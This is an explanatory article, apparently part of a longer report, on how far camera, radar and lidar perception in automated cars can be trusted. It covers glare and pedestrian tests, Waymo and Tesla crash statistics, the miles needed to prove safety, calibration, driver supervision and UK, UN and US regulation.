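The best test would drive two cars through the same glare and fog, identical except that one has only cameras and the other has added sensors, but published tests don't meet that standard.

The closest road test in glare comes from *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022). The Duke University team rented three cars each of two unnamed 2021 models, drove them 240 times along 4.5 miles of motorway, half the time with the sun low, and recorded how often each car reminded the driver to hold the wheel. With the sun in view, one model gave 121 reminders when the sun was low and 44 when it was high. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the car was adapting to the greater risk.

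The better explanation is probably that a low sun stayed in view for longer. That model issued reminders at fairly regular intervals of about 34 seconds, and gave nearly as many in total with a high sun (292) as with a low one (317). The test did not measure how well either model detected other vehicles in glare.

Their second test used an inflatable pedestrian on a track under a high, bright sun. One model never detected the dummy in 120 runs. The other detected it in 122 of 123 runs but braked in only 103, and three times it sped up. One of the three cars of that model typically detected the dummy about 30 metres later than the other two. Cummings and colleagues do not name the models, so we can't tell whether sensors explain the difference between them, and an inflatable dummy may not look like a person to every network. But cars of the same model can evidently differ in how well they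 detect the same object, perhaps because of a badly aligned camera.

Cameras with good software can outperform cameras and radar with poor software. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported tests of automatic braking in which a dummy crossed a dark road wearing clothes with reflective strips. A Honda and a Mazda, which use a camera and radar, hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs. A Subaru that relies on a pair of cameras hit it once. The strips help human drivers recognise a pedestrian, but they apparently interfered with pedestrian detection in the Honda and Mazda.

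Laboratory comparisons favour combined sensors more clearly. Zhijian Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, scored networks on how many objects they found in recorded street scenes and how well they placed them, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 34 | 14 |
| Lidar | 63 | 35 |
| Cameras and lidar | 69 | 43 |

Camera-only networks have improved a great deal since then. The test also excluded objects that no radar or lidar point had hit, which removed cases where a camera might have had the advantage. Lidar's lead at night is still expected, because lidar emits its own light.

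Cummings and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that cameras alone could prevent only about 30% of avoidable pedestrian deaths. The estimate is based on crash records and assumptions about when each sensor works, not road tests. Most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions about how well cameras work at night.

### What Waymo and Chinese carmakers chose

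Waymo's sixth-generation car has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Their fields of view overlap, and Waymo says one type of sensor can cover for another in darkness and bad weather. This matters more in a driverless car because there is no driver to take over when the car can't see well enough to continue. It has to find a safe place to stop using whatever sensors still work.

Even this set of sensors has limits. In April 2023, thick fog halted five Waymo cars in San Francisco, and they blocked a residential street. The cars had, however, detected that they could not continue. Tesla's driverless cars have to do the same with cameras alone, and an on-screen warning does not help when there is no driver to take over.

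Chinese carmakers disagree about lidar. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 without lidar hit a barrier at motorway roadworks in Anhui province shortly after its driver took over from the automated system, and three people died. Nobody has shown that lidar would have prevented the crash, but Xiaomi made the sensor standard on its next model, the YU7, a few months later.

XPeng removed lidar from its new cars in 2024. BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, put driver assistance without lidar in its cheaper models in 2025 and reserved lidar for more expensive ones. Both companies left lidar out because of price pressure but kept radar, so these cars do not rely on cameras alone in fog.

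## How far should automated perception be trusted, and what would show it?

Carmakers disagree about which sensors to use, and crash counts alone can't easily show who is right. Death counts become meaningful only after hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and even an excellent record could reflect careful driving rather than good perception.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is r per mile. The chance that it drives m miles without a death is e^(−rm). Observers can be 95% confident that the rate is below r once that chance has fallen to 5%:

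e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of the year. A fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12, which reduces the distance to about 267 million miles.

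Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles of driving to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Their 2016 report for the research institute RAND, *Driving to Safety*, concluded that developers could never test-drive that far before putting cars on sale. At the time, no company had logged more than about 1.3 million automated miles. Waymo has since covered 271 million driverless miles, mostly carrying paying passengers.

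Waymo cannot use the simple formula, though, because its cars have been in fatal crashes. In 2025, at least two people died in crashes where another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo. These deaths count regardless of who caused them, as they do in the national rate. One death raises the required distance to about 465 million miles, and two raise it to about 617 million.

Other estimates run to billions of miles, mostly because they are for a harder task. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement on human drivers, and Mobileye estimated 30 billion for a 99.9% improvement. The paper criticizes these models for assuming a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

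Less severe crashes give an answer much sooner because they are common. The table applies the same formula to the human rates that Waymo uses for the cities it serves, with the national death rate for comparison:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crash |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
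| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0102 | 294 million |

A low injury rate is evidence of a low death rate only if an automated fleet's crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes. A car that avoids almost every minor collision in town but fails to detect a stopped lorry in low sun would break that assumption.

Evidence from past driving also becomes weaker when the software changes. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions. But the fault that sent its cars past stopped school buses arrived in a single release, so 200 million miles driven before that release would not have revealed it.

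### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its driverless miles and crashes and compares the crashes with an estimate for average drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts as if the human benchmark were exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
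|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance cannot explain differences of this size, though some of the figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but average drivers would have had only about 1.9 of them over the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there, with about a 15% chance of having none.

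The types of crash show more about what the cars do well. Average drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15. For pedestrians the figures are 93 and 7. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 169 and 88, probably because Waymo was usually the car in front, and better perception does little to stop another driver from hitting a car from behind. Smart Cities Dive reports that a study of federal crash reports found that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars only 40% less often.

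### How Waymo built the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries, where the reductions are at least as large.

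Comparisons of crash rates between automated fleets and human drivers often mix units. Two cars that collide make one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US rate per million miles was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company counts every crash that involves one of its own cars, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would overstate the fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.8.

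Waymo acknowledges gaps in its comparison. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. Its cities have no appreciable snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. Waymo cars are sometimes empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by a similar amount.

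### Criticisms and an independent check

In an October podcast, *Tesla's safety claims under scrutiny* (2026), the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, mocked Waymo's "10x safer" claim and "conflicted research". The multiple does depend on which crashes one counts, since the reductions in the table correspond to about 19 times fewer serious crashes but only five to six times fewer injury crashes. Waymo's researchers did write the papers behind its method, but the journals had them reviewed and anyone can download the data.

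The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a statistical range of roughly 60% to 76%.

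About half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, so the human crash rate is probably an underestimate, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison. But the researchers' judgements about which crashes to exclude could have favoured Waymo.

The study found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the gap may reflect inconsistent decisions about which crashes are police-reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

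Streetsblog also calls the human bar "way too low", since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. If drivers are distracted half the time and distraction doubles their risk, as the American study of cameras in cars suggested, an undistracted driver crashes at two-thirds of the average rate. By this rough calculation, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 73% compared with an undistracted driver, instead of 82% compared with the average. Even if careful drivers crashed half as often as average ones, it would be 64%. Waymo says it cannot do this comparison properly because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

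A harder objection to answer is that some failures never become crashes. A Verge article reposted by thevergetoday describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. Most of the drives past school buses and into closed lanes are also missing from that data. A company's cars can therefore have an excellent crash record and still misread police officers.

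### Tesla's supervised record

Tesla's main figures concern *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a pseudonymous critic of the company, Tesla claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

Tesla calculates the American average by dividing total vehicle miles by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. The federal data do not separate highway from other driving in a comparable way, so Tesla splits the average using the pattern in its own manually driven cars. Airbags do not always deploy in cars that are towed, so the human crash count may include milder crashes than Tesla counts for itself, which would make human drivers look worse. Leaving out unreported crashes has the opposite effect. Tesla admits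 that its assumptions could skew the average in either direction.

It describes a comparison between Teslas driven by the software and Teslas driven by hand as more direct. This removes differences between makes of car, but owners choose when to switch the system on. If they use it on easy roads and take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the manual miles will include more of the dangerous conditions. Tesla separates its results by type of road but not by other factors such as traffic density or the complexity of the situation.

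Crash reports to NHTSA are rising. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes involving Tesla driver assistance in July 2026, including four fatal crashes that the public had not connected with the software. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three other fatal crashes revealed by redacted federal records. Motorhead found 950 crashes with airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026. Over a year, crashes rose by 186% off the highway and by 160% on it.

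These crash counts don't measure risk without the number of miles driven. Companies must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, whether or not it was to blame, but they don't have to report miles. If more cars use the software, crashes could rise even as each mile becomes safer. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles and that Tesla's own reports also show fewer miles between collisions. More city driving could explain part of this, since city miles rose from 36% to 42% of the total in about a year.

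Whatever the true crash rate of Tesla's supervised cars, it measures the software and the driver together. When a driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, none is recorded, even though the software failed. To show from supervised miles how the cars would do alone, Tesla would need to publish the interventions and simulate what would have happened without them.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla told investors in July 2026 that its unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla can decide which incidents count as notable. Even if there were no injury crashes, the rule of three would show only that the rate is below 7.9 per million miles, which is more than twice the human rate in Waymo's cities. Average drivers in Austin, who have 3.25 injury crashes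 per million miles, would have a 29% chance of covering the same distance without one.

Earlier criticism had the opposite weakness. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing four times as often as people by Tesla's own measure, and more often still by NHTSA's. But companies had to report minor scrapes that private drivers would not report to the police, and IIHS discarded most such reports before comparing. NHTSA narrowed this gap in 2025 by raising the damage threshold for reporting, so Tesla's later crashes need a smaller correction than the ones IIHS studied. Fortune also notes that Tesla revised its report on a July 2025 crash, first listed as property damage only, to add that someone had gone to hospital.

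Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, was in eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. The details make that less alarming. Four crashes happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Without the Cybercab's mileage and a fuller account of each crash, the crash count doesn't support a judgement either way.

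### Why a safe car need not see like a person

Waymo's safety record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than average drivers on the streets they use. It is much weaker evidence of how well the cars perceive the road, because a car can make up for poor perception in several ways.

Maps and lidar can supply information the cameras miss. A company can keep its cars off difficult roads or, as Tesla does in Austin, off the road late at night. Remote staff can help the car interpret a confusing scene when the car sends a request. Waymo cites an independent audit of its remote assistance and says its cars remain autonomous. That may be right, but the crash rate still reflects any help the staff gave. Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's latest reports on Tesla's robotaxis.

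Careful driving also accounts for much of Waymo's lower crash rate. By IIHS's 2020 estimate, perfect perception and wakefulness alone would prevent only about a third of crashes. Waymo's reductions are about twice that or more, so much of them must come from something else, such as keeping to the speed limit and leaving bigger gaps. A car with slightly worse vision than a person's could therefore have a much better crash record.

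The record also comes from one combination of sensors, maps and cities, so it does not carry over to a camera-only car. Similarly, a good record for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would not show that the same cameras work well in fog in another city.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

Waymo built a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" to separate the effects of seeing and reacting from those of sobriety and patience. The modeled driver has an ordinary person's response time, and only its unbroken attention is superhuman, though a 2022 article reposted by techyes as *Waymo pitted its autonomous vehicles against a virtual superhuman driver* calls the driver itself superhuman.

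That time varies from case to case. The researchers used recordings of real crashes and near-crashes to estimate when a typical driver would have realised that the situation had changed. The modelled driver responds later to a car drifting slowly towards the lane than to one braking hard ahead, which is clear at once, because the evidence of the drift builds up gradually. The simulation then lets this driver brake or swerve, puts Waymo's software in the same position, and compares the outcomes.

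In the reconstructed fatal crashes described earlier, Waymo's software avoided 75% of the crashes and the model avoided 62.5%. If the set held 16 crashes, as those percentages suggest, the difference is two crashes. In an earlier simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided 82% of crashes when it had to respond to another driver's mistake and 100% when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash. The 100% is less impressive because the software only had to avoid repeating that driver's mistake.

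Many simulators give the driving software a list of objects and their positions, so the test skips perception. Engineers can avoid this by generating raw camera, lidar and radar signals, but then the result depends on how realistic the generated glare, rain and dirt are.

### Scenario tests

On a test track, engineers can repeatedly make a dummy step out from behind a parked car at the same spot. They can change one condition at a time, such as the dummy's clothes or the height of the sun, to see when detection starts to fail. If they record when the software first detects the dummy as well as when the car brakes, they can tell a perception failure from a bad decision.

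The arithmetic for miles also applies to track tests. If a car passes 120 runs in a row, we can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about one run in 40, but even a rate just below that would be far too high for pedestrians on real streets. Track tests are therefore better at exposing weaknesses than at proving reliability. Developers also know the standard scenarios in advance and can train for them, so testers need some secret ones.

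To compare automated perception with human vision, researchers should test volunteers in the same scenarios as the car without telling them what is coming, and ideally measure the car's detection times on the same scale as the volunteers'. Published tests have rarely done both.

### Does the car know how sure it is?

A perception system attaches a confidence score to each detection, and its score is well calibrated if things it reports with 90% confidence are real 90% of the time. Engineers usually sort the detections into groups with similar confidence and calculate

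calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of detections in group b and N is the total. Suppose a system makes 800 detections at 95% confidence, of which 760 are right, and 200 at 60%, of which 90 are right. The first group is perfectly calibrated, and the second is right only 45% of the time. The calibration error is 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, which sounds harmless, although the system is badly overconfident in exactly the cases where it is unsure.

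Calibration matters because the braking rule depends on it. With the 0.1% threshold from the earlier example, a system that reports 0.05% when the true probability is 0.5% will fail to brake for objects it has detected. To confirm the 0.1% rate to within 20%, engineers would need about 100,000 objects with that rating, of which about 100 should be real.

Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the deep networks of the time were overconfident, and that dividing all their scores by one well-chosen constant fixed most of the problem. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed that calibration tends to worsen as pictures become less like the training images, so a network calibrated in sunshine may be overconfident in fog. Some newer designs are better calibrated, but a developer still has to check each condition separately. These calibration tests don't catch objects the system missed, because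 a missed object has no confidence score.

### What an average score hides

Detection scores usually treat each object in each picture as a separate case, so they don't show whether the car repeatedly misses the same person, which is what matters on the road.

Two detectors can miss pedestrians at the same rate but pose very different risks. Suppose each is tested on 1,000 pedestrians, each in view for 100 frames, and both miss 1% of the time. The first detector's misses are random, so it usually loses a pedestrian for only one frame, a thirtieth of a second. The second detects 990 pedestrians in every frame and never detects the other ten, perhaps because they are in wheelchairs or carrying something large, so a car relying on it is much more likely to hit someone.

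An average also doesn't show which misses are dangerous. In 2020 Jonah Philion and colleagues proposed scoring a detector by its effect on driving. Their method runs a planning network twice, once with the objects the detector found and once with the objects that were really there, and measures how much the planned path changes. Missing a child in front of the bumper would change the path far more than missing a parked car on a side street. The score depends on the planner, however, so a detector that missed children would not be penalized if the planner ignored them.

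### The person asked to supervise

IIHS points to two reasons why people supervise driver assistance badly: watching a machine is monotonous, and many drivers trust the technology too much.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 34 people in a simulator built around a real Peugeot. The route ran through country roads, suburbs and a motorway with roadworks and a traffic jam, and control alternated between the person and the car. When people drove, they kept their eyes on the road. When the car drove, they looked for long stretches at the tablet that showed what the car was doing, though they had no film or game to distract them. The paper cites an earlier study in which drivers spent 75.4% of their gaze on the road when driving manually and 41.2% under automation. The simulator imitated a Level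 3 car, which asks the driver to take over when necessary, so people had more reason to look away than they would in a Level 2 car.

Even a driver who is watching the road may not see an automated car's mistake coming. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 clips that owners had posted of their cars making mistakes. About 43% showed risky lane changes or wrong turns, 31% unstable lane keeping, 20% sudden braking or late detection of an obstacle, and 7% traffic violations. More than 400 people watched the clips, and two-thirds failed to recognise the risk before the mistake happened. Although the participants were watching videos rather than riding in the car, and owners tend to post surprising failures, the result suggests that the moments before a mistake often look like ordinary driving.

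In an experiment that Trent Victor and colleagues reported in 2018, 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour before it drove towards a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. Twenty-one of them crashed, although they had their eyes on the road and had been told that the system had limits. They saw the object but expected the car to avoid it.

A better system can therefore make the pair less safe. The numbers here are invented:

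| | Software makes a serious error every | Driver catches | Uncaught error every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre software | 1,000 miles | 99% | 100,000 miles |
| Good software | 10,000 miles | 80% | 50,000 miles |

Mediocre software gives the driver constant practice and keeps them suspicious, but with good software, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year meets about one serious error a year and has stopped expecting it. Safety improves again only when errors become so rare that the driver's inattention hardly matters, and nobody knows exactly how rare that is.

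Errors that no person would make add to the difficulty of supervising the car, because they happen when the driver expects none. Drivers are slow to take over even after an alarm. Without one, they first have to realise that the car has failed to detect something. Often the best sign is that the car has not begun to brake, and by then it has used up some of its stopping distance.

Camera systems that watch the driver's eyes can detect a glance at a phone, but they cannot easily detect when a driver is looking at a stopped lorry and assuming the car will stop.

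### Legal standards in late 2026

British law sets a higher standard for automated vehicles than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The phrase comes from the test for careless driving, so courts have long experience of applying it to people. Average crash rates include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, who fall short of that standard. Waymo's model of an attentive driver is closer to the British standard than its comparison with human crash rates is.

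To be authorised, a car must also be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Once it is authorised, the person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how it drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots earlier, so in late 2026 the standard had been enacted but was largely untested.

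UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside North America apply, covers cars that keep their lane without supervision on motorways. It took effect in 2021, and later amendments allow speeds up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To determine which collisions are preventable when another car cuts in, the regulation models a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to respond, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 100 km/h, this driver travels 32 metres before the brakes begin to act. Manufacturers can test their systems directly against these figures.

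The same regulation requires the system to cope with conditions that shorten its detection range, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. American investigators are examining whether Tesla's software does this adequately in glare and fog, but that software is driver assistance, which Regulation 157 does not cover. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance and requires the system to monitor drivers and warn them when they look away for more than a few seconds.

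In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving, which again uses the competent and careful driver as the standard. Manufacturers must defend a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to an approval authority. Track tests, road tests and reporting after the cars are on sale support the safety case. The final vote was due in June, and UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after that vote, so the regulation was unlikely to apply before 2027.

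The United States has no federal test of how well an automated car sees. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA steps in when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, which is how the school bus and roadworks failures led to recalls. States add their own conditions, as California did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.
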